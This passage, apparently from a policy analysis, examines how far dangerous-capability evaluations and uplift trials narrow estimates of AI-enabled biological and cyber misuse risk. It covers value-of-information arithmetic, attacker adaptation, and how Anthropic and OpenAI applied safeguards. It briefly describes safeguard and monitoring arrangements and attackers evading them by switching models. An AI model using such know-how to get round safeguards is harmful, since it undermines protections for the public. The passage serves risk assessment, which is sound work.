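| Severity | 2.0 | 33% |
| Total risk from science graduates | 3.5 | 100% |

Perfect knowledge of laboratory success would narrow the interval for total risk from 3.5 orders of magnitude to 3.1, and adding perfect knowledge of operational success would narrow it to 3.0. Intent and severity account for two thirds of the log variance, so a developer that knew everything else would still face an interval of 2.8 orders of magnitude.

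The same is true of AI-added risk. Suppose a developer knew that its model raised the laboratory success rate of science graduates by exactly 10 percentage points and changed nothing else. The median estimate of AI-added risk from this group would be about 3,100 deaths a year, with a 90% interval from about 90 to 107,000.

Laboratory success's share of the log variance depends on how wide Righetti made the other intervals, and two of those widths are questionable. His interval for take-off spans only 0.6 orders of magnitude, although survey respondents split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a virus that could cause an epidemic. If it spanned two orders of magnitude, laboratory success would account for 16% of the log variance instead of 21%.

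His interval for severity, however, may be too wide for this purpose. It runs from the size of a large Ebola outbreak to somewhat below that of COVID-19, so it partly reflects chance differences between epidemics, not just uncertainty about the average. His estimates of the average from most sources range from 0.4 to 4.5 million deaths, depending largely on how they treat rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. If the severity interval covered only that range, the share for laboratory success would rise to 28%.

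The interval of 3.5 orders of magnitude is also much wider than the 2.4 orders that Righetti publishes for total risk. His total is the sum of the risks from three groups, so it is very low only if all three risks are very low. This narrows the interval if the errors for the three groups are independent. But if he has overestimated intent among science graduates, he may well have overestimated it among people with doctorates too, and the true interval for the total would then be wider than the published one.

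Adding up the groups does not explain the whole difference. The published interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1.8 orders of magnitude wide, and the interval for severity is two orders wide. Combining them should give an interval of about 2.7 orders for deaths, not 2.4. The simulation may have used a narrower distribution for severity than the table implies. With the wider intervals, learning whether a model meets the scenario's conditions would remove 20% of the log variance instead of 25%.

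### Diminishing returns to precision

No trial measures laboratory success perfectly, but a trial doesn't need to be perfect to achieve most of the possible narrowing. For independent factors:

Log variance of total risk after a study = log variance of laboratory success that remains + log variance of everything else

The study reduces only the uncertainty about laboratory success. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the log variance, so for science graduates the interval for total risk spans √(w² + 3.07²) orders of magnitude, where w is the width remaining for laboratory success and 3.07 is the combined width for all other factors. Once w is well below 3.07, reducing it further barely narrows the total.

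The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving w. The middle column gives the approximate number of participants a developer would need to estimate a true success rate of 1% that precisely from successes and failures alone.

| Interval for laboratory success, in orders | Participants | Interval for total risk, in orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | None | 3.47 |
| 0.8 | 320 | 3.18 |
| 0.4 | 1,300 | 3.10 |
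| 0.2 | 5,000 | 3.08 |
| 0 | No finite number | 3.07 |

The first 320 participants provide about three quarters of the possible narrowing. The next thousand or so narrow the interval by another 0.08 orders of magnitude, and the 3,700 after that by about 0.02. Even a trial with 320 participants would be about twice as large as the Active Site trial.

A large uplift would take far fewer participants to measure. If 11% of participants succeeded with AI, about 26 people in that group would be enough for an interval of 0.8 orders of magnitude, because successes would be more common. Measuring how rarely people succeed without AI takes many more participants. But if AI raises the rate to 11%, the developer doesn't need to know whether the rate without it was 0.1% or 1%, because the uplift is between 10 and 11 percentage points either way.

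Even with unlimited participants, the developer would learn only what happens under the trial's conditions. Suppose the ratio of real attackers' success rate to the trial's has a 90% interval one order of magnitude wide. The interval for total risk would then always be at least 3.2 orders of magnitude wide. Beyond a few hundred participants, a more realistic trial would therefore narrow the estimate more than a larger one.

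Measuring uplift precisely would help more if the other factors were less uncertain. If the intervals for intent and severity were each one order of magnitude wide instead of two, laboratory success would account for 43% of the log variance, and measuring it perfectly would narrow the interval for total risk from about 2.5 orders to 1.9. Research on intent therefore makes research on uplift more useful, and vice versa, at least if the aim is a narrow estimate.

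### Cyber misuse as a comparison

Cyberattacks are common, so a risk model for them should have better data on intent and severity. SaferAI built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware or the disruption of infrastructure. The modellers used a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics to divide the attacks into steps. They estimated each model's baseline, the risk without AI, from threat intelligence and historical cases, and one expert in the relevant area checked it.

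For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the risk factors would change with increasingly capable AI systems, then discussed and revised their estimates (a Delphi study). For the other eight, language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates. The modellers then used Monte Carlo simulation, as Righetti did, to get a distribution of yearly economic damage.

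In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised total risk above the baseline. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage. The cyber report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark task they were considering got harder. The greater disagreement about quantities is partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. A step that already succeeds half the time can become at most twice as likely to succeed, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold. But the pattern resembles the one in biology, where intent and severity have the widest intervals. In both cases, the most uncertain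 factors are not the ones that benchmarks and trials inform most directly.

The simulated experts came close to the human experts on probabilities, but predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. They were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about more capable AI systems. Intervals based on their answers may therefore be too narrow, particularly for the factors where the human experts disagreed most. The cyber report's models are intended to help evaluators find where new benchmarks would reduce uncertainty the most. If most of the uncertainty is about attacker numbers and damage, a better benchmark of hacking skill would reduce total uncertainty only a little.

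### Whether recorded attacks help

A record of past attacks can make the baseline much more precise. If attacks occur independently, a count of 1,000 in a year is enough to estimate the underlying rate to within about 5%. The real uncertainty is larger because many victims don't report attacks, and failed attempts are less likely to leave a record. Still, the interval for the estimate of worldwide cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use spans only one order of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for Righetti's baseline.

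Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk. For the epidemics in the GovAI model, that limit is loose. Thirty years without such an epidemic would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 0.02%, the bottom of Righetti's interval, and 66% likely if it were 1.4%, the top. Thirty years without one therefore favors the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, although the two risks differ by a factor of 70.

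Evaluations remove a larger share of the uncertainty about total harm when the baseline is more precise. Suppose the 90% interval for yearly harm from some kind of cyberattack spanned one order of magnitude, both with and without AI, and a dangerous model would multiply the harm by seven. With a 50/50 prior on whether the model was dangerous, finding out would remove about 66% of the variance in log harm, compared with 25% in the biological case.

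That comparison is too favourable to cyber, because data on past attacks is little help in predicting what a new AI system will change. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm directly attributable to AI. We cannot infer from last year's number of attackers how many more people would start if attacks became easier, and the experts in the Delphi study disagreed widely about such changes. Suppose that AI's effects on attacker numbers, attempts and damage each added uncertainty one order of magnitude wide to the case with the dangerous model. Learning whether the model was dangerous would then remove about 44% of the log variance. This is still more than in biology, but by a much smaller margin.

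Modellers of cyber risk can also find out sooner whether they were wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly damage then stays flat, the modellers know they need to revise the model. Modellers of biological risk would have to wait much longer. If AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, as in Righetti's scenario, the chance of seeing no epidemic in the following ten years would fall only from 98.5% to 90%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence against a model that predicted the increase.

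The advantage of cyber data probably shrinks for the worst attacks. Ransomware is common enough for modellers to estimate how often criminals try it and what it costs. A successful attack that disrupts infrastructure across a country would be much rarer, and its cost would depend on details that modellers can't learn from smaller incidents. For such attacks, intent and severity could be almost as uncertain as they are in biology.

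## Whether uplift is worth measuring while intent and severity are unknown

On Righetti's figures, perfect knowledge of laboratory success would narrow the interval for science graduates only from 3.5 orders of magnitude to 3.1. But an evaluation that leaves total risk almost as uncertain as before can still change a developer's decision about safeguards, so better evaluations may be worth funding before anyone knows how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

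### The sceptical argument

Written out in steps, the case against better evaluations is:

1. Total risk is a product of several factors, including uplift, intent and severity.
2. Estimates of intent and severity are uncertain by orders of magnitude.
3. Dangerous capability evaluations inform neither of them.
4. So even a perfect evaluation would barely narrow the estimate of total risk.
5. So better evaluations are worth little.

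In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made part of this case by arguing that access to information is usually only an early stage of a biological attack, so attacks may remain unlikely even if AI greatly improves that access. They knew of no empirical study connecting such access to the later stages, and recommended analysing the whole chain of stages instead of only a model's biological capabilities. The models they discussed are long out of date, and the Active Site trial has since covered laboratory work, although no laboratory trial covers intent or severity.

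A careful sceptic could accept that AI can be harmful and that some evaluations are useful, but doubt that an uplift trial would add enough to the benchmark scores the developer already has. A trial takes money and scarce researchers who could be working on safeguards. An exact figure for uplift might even do harm if it made a risk estimate look rigorous when the other factors in it, intent and severity, were guesses.

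The claim that measuring uplift barely narrows the risk estimate is roughly right for biology, but it doesn't follow that the measurement is worth little. Its value depends on whether it can change a decision, a point Brown and Cox (2011) make about terrorism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. The sceptic would need to claim instead that information which barely improves a prediction cannot improve a decision.

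### Two uncertain factors and one safeguard

An invented example shows why that claim is false. Uplift is either 0.1 or 1, and intent times severity is either 1 or 100. All four combinations are equally likely, so the harm is 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, with an average of about 27.8. A safeguard would remove all of the harm. Uplift accounts for 20% of the log variance, about the same share as laboratory success in Righetti's model.

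The table shows how much the developer would gain, on average, from learning each quantity exactly before it decides.

| Cost of the safeguard | Choice without information | Value of learning uplift | Value of learning intent × severity | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Add it | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | Add it | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 30 | Leave it out | 10.3 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 52 | Leave it out | 0 | 1.5 | 12 |

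If the safeguard costs 4, the sceptic is right. Even if uplift turns out to be low, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50.5, or about 5, so the developer keeps the safeguard. Learning that intent times severity is only 1 would reduce the expected harm to 0.55, and dropping the safeguard would then save about 3.5. This happens half the time, so learning intent times severity is worth about 1.7. Knowing uplift as well would not change the decision, because the harm is at most 1 when intent times severity is low and at least 10 when it is high.

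If the safeguard costs 10, low uplift is enough to make it not worth keeping. Half the time, the developer would drop it and save about 5.

If the safeguard costs 30, the developer would leave it out without further information, because the expected harm is slightly lower, at 27.8. Learning that uplift is high raises the expected harm to 50.5, so the developer adds the safeguard and gains 20.5. Learning uplift is therefore worth 10.3, more than four fifths of the value of learning intent times severity, although uplift accounts for only a fifth of the log variance. Once uplift is known, the harm is still uncertain by a factor of 100 (it is either 1 or 100 if uplift is high), but the developer decides based on expected harm, which is ten times higher when uplift is high than when it is low.

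If the safeguard costs 52, learning uplift alone is again worth nothing, because even high uplift raises the expected harm only to 50.5. Learning that intent times severity is high raises it to 55, which justifies the safeguard by a margin of 3. The safeguard is worth its cost only when both factors are high, which happens one time in four and brings the harm to 100. A developer who knows both factors can add it only then, for a gain of 48.

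### When two answers are worth more together

In the last row, the separate values of the two pieces of information add up to 1.5, but getting both is worth 12 to the developer. Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, calls this superadditive value and derives conditions for it in decisions between two actions with two independent risks. He points out that superadditivity affects how risk managers should divide their resources between different kinds of information. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) reports that for a large proportion of decision problems, the values of perfect information are not even approximately additive.

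Funders who assess misuse research projects separately can reject projects that are worth funding together. Suppose the safeguard costs 52, and one funder considers an uplift trial while another considers a study of intent and severity, each costing 3. Each funder would correctly calculate that its own project is not worth the money, so neither project would happen, even though together they would cost 6 and be worth 12.

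Two pieces of information can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. If the safeguard costs 30, the separate values add up to 22.8, but learning both is worth only 17.5, because the developer can learn a good deal about whether to add the safeguard from either one alone. A trial's value therefore depends on what else the developer will know when it decides. *Complementarity in Choice of Information* makes this point about information in general. Suppose there were an even chance that a security agency would reveal intent times severity before the decision. Learning uplift would then be worth about 5.3 if the safeguard cost 52, although by itself it is worth nothing at that cost. If the safeguard cost 10, the same chance would halve the value of learning uplift, from 2.5 to 1.2.

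Not knowing intent and severity can therefore make an uplift trial either more or less valuable. The sceptic assumes it always makes the trial less valuable.

### The most that information can be worth

The value of any evaluation to a single decision has an upper limit. Let H be the harm a safeguard would prevent and c the cost of the safeguard.

If the developer would otherwise add the safeguard:

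Value of perfect information = E[max(c − H, 0)] ≤ c

If it would otherwise leave the safeguard out:

Value of perfect information = E[max(H − c, 0)] ≤ E[H]

Without further information, a developer adds the safeguard when its cost, c, is below the expected harm, E[H]. Information can then save the developer at most c, which happens if it learns that there is no harm to prevent. Otherwise, the developer leaves the safeguard out and bears the expected harm. Information can then save it at most E[H], which would require avoiding all of the harm at no cost. The value of information therefore can't exceed the smaller of c and E[H]. In the example, the limits are 4, 10, 27.8 and 27.8.

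This supports the sceptic when a safeguard is cheap. If refusing certain requests costs a developer $2 million a year, counting the inconvenience to users, a study of uplift can be worth at most $2 million a year to the decision about whether to refuse them. SecureBio puts the cost of a well-powered trial in the millions, and the next model may make its results obsolete within a year, so the developer should refuse the requests without running one. But if the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, a $5 million trial would pay for itself in expectation with even a 0.5% chance of showing that there was nothing to prevent.

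The limits apply to each decision separately, so a trial that informs decisions by ten developers, or about several successive models, can be worth the sum of its value for each decision. The limits also assume that the developer would otherwise make the best choice given present information. If it would otherwise leave out a safeguard it should add, an evaluation that persuades it to add one could be worth more than the safeguard costs.

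### A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year

In the scenario where an AI system helps with both laboratory work and planning, Righetti estimates that AI adds about $100 billion a year in harm, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. He gets the central figure by valuing each life at about $8.75 million. A hypothetical safeguard that cost $1 billion a year, including the burden on legitimate users, would break even if it prevented about 114 deaths a year, or about 1% of the deaths that AI adds in the scenario.

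The safeguard would be worth adding anywhere in Righetti's range if it prevented more than a tenth of the harm. If it prevented all the harm, it would be worth adding unless the harm were at least a hundred times lower than his central estimate. A sceptic could reach a figure that low by assuming that fewer people would attempt an attack. In one of his methods, Righetti counts people with beliefs that might motivate such an attack and multiplies by how often extremists act violently on their beliefs. His lowest result is 0.00002 attempts per million people per year, 1,500 times below the rate he uses for science graduates. He treats it as a lower bound because ideology is only one possible motive and he considered only three ideologies. A sceptic who took it as the best estimate would reject the safeguard, but one who merely thought Righetti's rate was ten times too high would not.

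A developer's estimates of intent and severity can therefore differ from Righetti's by a large factor and still lead to the same choice. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which one verified case of a model giving actionable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often the model would give such help.

The value of measuring uplift depends on what the developer believes beforehand. Suppose it thinks its model has a 10% chance of meeting the scenario's conditions and otherwise adds no harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so it adds the safeguard. An evaluation that settled the question would be worth $900 million a year, because in nine cases out of ten the developer could drop the safeguard and save $1 billion. Learning intent, severity and everything else about the scenario would be worth at most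 $50 million a year, because the developer would then drop the safeguard only if the scenario's harm was below $10 billion, which has about a 5% chance on Righetti's range.

That comparison overstates the value of evaluations, because a model that falls short of the scenario's conditions could still add harm. If harm is proportional to uplift, and 10 percentage points of uplift add $100 billion in harm, each point adds $10 billion. The $1 billion safeguard is then worth adding at any uplift above a tenth of a point, and no feasible trial could show that uplift was below that level.

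Before the Active Site trial, the median forecast was an uplift of 15 points. Afterwards, with the flat priors used earlier and any negative effect of AI counted as zero, the expected uplift was about one point. At $10 billion a point, expected harm would fall from $150 billion a year to about $10 billion. The developer should keep the $1 billion safeguard at either level of harm, so the trial would have no value for that decision. But if the only effective measure were to withhold the model, at a cost of $50 billion a year, the trial would change the decision from withholding the model to releasing it.

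The trial would change some people's decisions about withholding the model without their learning more about intent or severity, even if they disagree about both. Withholding the model is worthwhile if each point of uplift causes more than $3.3 billion of expected harm before the trial, or more than $50 billion after it. The trial would therefore change the choice of anyone whose estimate was between a third of Righetti's and five times as high. These figures assume that the trial's tasks are equivalent to those in Righetti's scenario, which they are not, and they don't cover models released since mid-2025. But the width of the range depends only on how far the trial moved the estimate of uplift, so an evaluation that moves the estimate further will change more people's decisions.

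### Comparisons in which intent and severity cancel

Some decisions don't require any estimate of intent or severity. If two models would face the same attackers, then the ratio of the harms they add is the ratio of their uplifts:

Harm added by model 1 / harm added by model 2 = (A × I × U₁ × S) / (A × I × U₂ × S) = U₁/U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two models' uplifts, and the other letters are the other factors in the four-factor model. The same holds for two safeguards on one model. If one safeguard would reduce uplift from 10 points to 2 and another would reduce it from 10 to 5, the first prevents 1.6 times as much harm, whether attacks are common or very rare. If they cost the same, the developer should choose the first, and needs only an evaluation that ranks them correctly to do so. A developer with a fixed safety budget can likewise rank safeguards by how many points of uplift each removes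 per dollar.

Intent and severity no longer cancel out when the safeguards differ in cost and the developer has no fixed budget. If the better safeguard costs $200 million more, the developer must know how much harm each point of uplift causes to judge whether removing three more points is worth the money. The developer also needs that figure to decide whether to spend anything at all.

The unknown factors can also fail to cancel out of a comparison if the models help different people. With Righetti's point estimates for the period without AI help, a one-point rise in laboratory success among science graduates would add about five times as many successful attacks as a one-point rise among people with laboratory doctorates. Science graduates have lower intent and are less likely to avoid the police, but their much larger numbers outweigh both. A developer comparing a model that mainly helps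 graduates with one that mainly helps experts would therefore need to know roughly how intent differs between the groups, but not its absolute level, because halving intent in both groups leaves the comparison unchanged.

Severity does not cancel out of a comparison between two models if one makes attacks more deadly and the other only makes them easier. Neither intent nor severity cancels when comparing biology with cyber misuse, so a developer could not tell from an uplift trial in each field which one deserves more of its money.

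### Whether capability affects intent

Evaluations don't measure intent, but they might still be informative about it if intent depends on what AI systems can do. Righetti assumes such a link when he doubles the rate of attempts for people without doctorates, which for science graduates means from 0.03 to 0.06 per million per year. He finds it intuitive that people would be more likely to spend three months on a project with a 20% chance of success than a year on one with a 1% chance.

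There is some historical evidence that difficulty deters attackers. Terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen, and some sources attribute this to the difficulty of doing so. Righetti also mentions that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. If difficulty deters people, making the work easier should increase the number who try.

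Righetti's results show how much the link could matter. Starting from a median of about 2,000 deaths a year, he varied laboratory success and intent among science graduates:

| What changes among science graduates | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Laboratory success rises to 10% | Under 10,000 |
| Intent rises to 1 per million | Under 33,000 |
| Both | Over 100,000 |

An intent of 1 per million is more than thirty times his baseline, so the last row is an extreme case. Still, an analyst who considered only one change at a time would miss most of the increase.

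A much smaller effect can make an evaluation worthwhile. In the two-factor example, suppose that high uplift doubles intent. The possible harms become 0.1, 10, 2 and 200, and uplift's share of the log variance rises from 20% to 30%. Without this effect, learning uplift is worth nothing when the safeguard costs 52. With it, the expected harm is 53, so the developer would add the safeguard by default. Learning that uplift is low would let the developer skip the safeguard and save a net 47. Uplift is low half the time, so learning it is worth about 23.

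The sceptic can reply that the doubling is only an assumption. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". According to the article, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This is good evidence that intent is low among skilled people, but it can't rule out the rates Righetti uses. For 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates, making 0.3 attempts per million people a year, he expects about one attempt every 22 years.

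In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns about "malicious (but otherwise average) people" who could rent AI to supply the intelligence they lack. His argument doesn't require AI to make anyone more malicious. If many people already want to kill on a large scale and lack only the ability, each point of uplift causes a lot of harm.

Intent also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. The COVID-19 pandemic apparently did not make biological weapons more prominent for ISIS or al-Qaeda, though it might have been expected to increase intent.

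Would-be attackers respond to what they think AI can do, which may differ from what a trial finds. In the Active Site trial, it was the people without AI who became more convinced of its value. Enthusiastic publicity could raise intent even if true uplift were zero. In that case, a developer that wanted to predict the number of attempts would learn more from studying what people believe about AI than from a capability evaluation.

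An evaluation can inform estimates of intent, but only through an assumption about how its results relate to intent, and nobody has measured that relationship. Righetti suggests modelling it formally. Evaluations can inform estimates of severity more directly, because a developer could test whether a model helps to identify more dangerous viruses. In Righetti's second scenario, such help makes epidemics deadlier.

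### Attackers who adapt

Brown and Cox raise a more basic objection to risk models that multiply the probability of an attack by its probability of success and its consequences. These models assume that the attacker's choice, like an earthquake, has a fixed probability that experts can estimate. But an attacker can investigate the options before choosing, and may respond to the defender's analysis. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong.

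In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. In a conventional analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the defences saves 576,000. The conventional analysis leads to the worse choice, even though its estimates of 30% and 60% are correct, because it ignores what the attacker might learn.

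The obvious way for attackers to adapt to an AI developer's safeguard is to switch to another model, and an uplift trial on one model cannot be used to measure the effect of that switching. If a safeguard drives half of the would-be attackers to a competitor's model that helps them just as much, it prevents only half the harm that the developer's model would have added, so that harm has to be twice as large for the safeguard to break even as it would if nobody switched.

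Adaptation also undermines the result that free information never hurts. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that in multiplayer games, more information can generally leave a player worse off unless the ways the game can change are restricted. Publishing a finding that a particular model gives large uplift might draw attackers to that model. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping the result private, but this makes it less useful to everyone else.

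Publishing evaluation results can also deter attacks. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can investigate both plans sometimes finds that neither would work and gives up, which lowers the chance of any attack from 100% to 72%. Similarly, publishing a trial in which novices mostly fail even with AI might discourage people who had overestimated how much AI would help them.

In a reply to their critics, Brown and Cox go further and say that asking analysts to take account of what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know things that the analysts don't. This is a reason to distrust estimates of intent, but it gives the sceptic limited support, because the calculation that uplift accounts for only a fifth of the log variance depends on the same multiplication of separate, fixed factors. If that model is wrong, the calculation can't show that uplift is unimportant.

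### The sceptic's replies

The value of learning uplift alone in the two-factor example depends on the costs chosen. It has value only if the safeguard costs between about 5 and 50, and a real safeguard might cost less or more. The $1 billion safeguard is a realistic example of one that is too cheap for a feasible trial to affect the decision. But developers usually have several possible measures, from refusing a few topics to not releasing the model at all, and their costs differ enormously. A trial is more likely to affect at least one of these choices than to affect any particular one.

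A better objection is that the example compares a perfect measurement with no evaluation, when developers already have benchmarks. Suppose a cheap benchmark correctly identifies high or low uplift 80% of the time. At a safeguard cost of 30, the benchmark alone is worth 5.7. A perfect trial afterwards would add only 4.5, compared with the 10.3 it would be worth without the benchmark. If the benchmark were right 95% of the time, the trial would add about 1.1. A trial is therefore worth more when benchmarks are less reliable. Benchmarks in biology are probably not very reliable, since the only large laboratory trial found much less uplift than written tests suggested.

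A trial that reveals most of what there is to know about uplift can easily be worth more than a study that reveals a little about intent. A sceptic might still want the money to go to research on intent and severity, because it is worth at least as much as research on uplift in every row of the example. But the example assumes that each quantity is learned exactly, and Righetti expects intent to be harder to narrow than the other factors, at least for anyone without access to secret intelligence.

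The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has a defensible average for intent times severity. The developer in the example knew that this product was either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and every value in the table depends on the average of 50.5. In practice, the reviewers of Righetti's model gave intervals that sometimes did not overlap. A developer that cannot estimate the expected harm from a point of uplift cannot say how much uplift would justify a safeguard, so it does not know how to act on the result of a trial.

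Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions in such cases, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the example, the developer would assume that intent times severity is 100. Without information about uplift, the worst-case expected harm is 55, which exceeds the safeguard's cost of 52, so the developer adds the safeguard. If it learns that uplift is low, the worst-case harm is 10, and it can leave the safeguard out. Measuring uplift reduces the worst-case expected loss from 52 to 31, so it is worth 21 to this developer, even though the developer has no opinion about how likely the worst case is. The measurement would be worth nothing to a developer who was sure of the average value of intent times severity.

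The sceptic can still ask where the upper limit of 100 comes from. If the limit were 10,000, the worst-case harm would be 1,000 even with low uplift. The developer would then add the safeguard whatever the trial's result, so it would gain nothing by measuring uplift.

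## How evaluation results have changed decisions so far

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave several new models stronger safeguards, although in each case their evaluation results had not settled whether the model needed them. The companies acted much like a defender who follows Brown and Cox's advice and prepares for the worst case it cannot exclude.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

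Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, the baseline. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It needs ASL-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes between two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold, and a high score on a rule-in test shows that it is above one. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run and typically involve uplift trials.

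For these two models, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

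Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were both below it. Anthropic still released Opus 4 under ASL-3, because its ratio of 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit of 2.8. Sonnet 4's interval is about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the limit. But if the figures are standard errors, the trial could not rule out a ratio above 2.8 for either model.

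Other tests also separated the models, though less cleanly. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 80% would have counted as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's scheme calls for further evaluation. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. Deloitte's red-teamers judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to increase harm, and Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for the model based on the evidence as a whole, though that evidence was weaker than "ruled out" suggests.

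A lower score for Opus 4 would probably not have changed what Anthropic did at launch. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic decided after releasing its previous model to protect its next most advanced one more strongly, whether or not it had shown that this was necessary. A much higher score might have led to ASL-4 protections. For Sonnet 4, results like those of Opus 4 would presumably have led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 protections. The evaluations therefore seem to have mattered most for the weaker model, where they spared Anthropic and its users the burden of stronger safeguards.

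### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to apply this rating to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the definition. OpenAI trained the system to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and added monitoring that flags suspicious requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who believed that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

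OpenAI then treated the main reasoning model in its GPT-5 release the same way, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026, it described the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models", with the safeguards it already used for the GPT-5 family. Those safeguards had become the default, so an ordinary biology result would no longer affect whether a new model got them, though a result could still show that the model needed stronger ones.

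In cyber misuse, evaluation results for successive models led to different actions. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex to be very capable but below its High threshold. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex reached that threshold, so it activated its High safeguards for cyber for the first time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than the system card in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

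According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. The arrangement depends on GPT-5.2 being safe enough to receive those requests, so evaluations of an older model can still matter after a newer one replaces it.

| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did | Would another result have changed this? |
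|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the ASL-3 threshold | Kept ASL-2 | Probably, if it had scored like Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 not ruled out, ASL-4 ruled out | Applied ASL-3 | Probably only a much higher one |
| ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High in biology | Applied High safeguards | Perhaps a convincing all-clear |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High in cyber | Did not apply High cyber safeguards | Probably, if OpenAI could not have ruled out High |
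| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber not ruled out | Applied High cyber safeguards | Probably, if it had been clearly below High |

The last column is a judgement, since neither company has run the alternative.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision threshold

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if models reach a threshold and also, in Anthropic's words, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. In the earlier safeguard example, this means the developer adds the safeguard unless the probability of serious uplift is very low, though the policy doesn't specify how low.

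A rule like this makes sense if the burden of the safeguard is small compared with the harm it might prevent. A developer that treats a risk as ruled out once its probability falls below 5% is acting as though the harm were at least 20 times as great as that burden. The rule would be hard to defend if the only effective safeguard were to withhold a very useful model.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the value of testing changes under such a rule. The harm is 100, as before, and the safeguard costs 5, so the threshold is 5%. The test catches 95% of the models that give serious uplift and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

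| Probability of serious uplift before the test | Choice without the test | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leave the safeguard out | 0 |
| 2% | Leave it out | 0.8 |
| 5% | Either | 3.6 |
| 10% | Add it | 3.1 |
| 30% | Add it | 1.4 |
| 50% | Add it | 0 |

If the developer starts with a probability of 1%, a positive result raises it only to 4.6%, and the developer still does nothing. A negative result lowers a starting probability of 50% to 5.9%, which is still high enough for the developer to keep the safeguard. The test is most useful when the developer is close to its threshold and unsure which side the model is on. This was probably the case for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.

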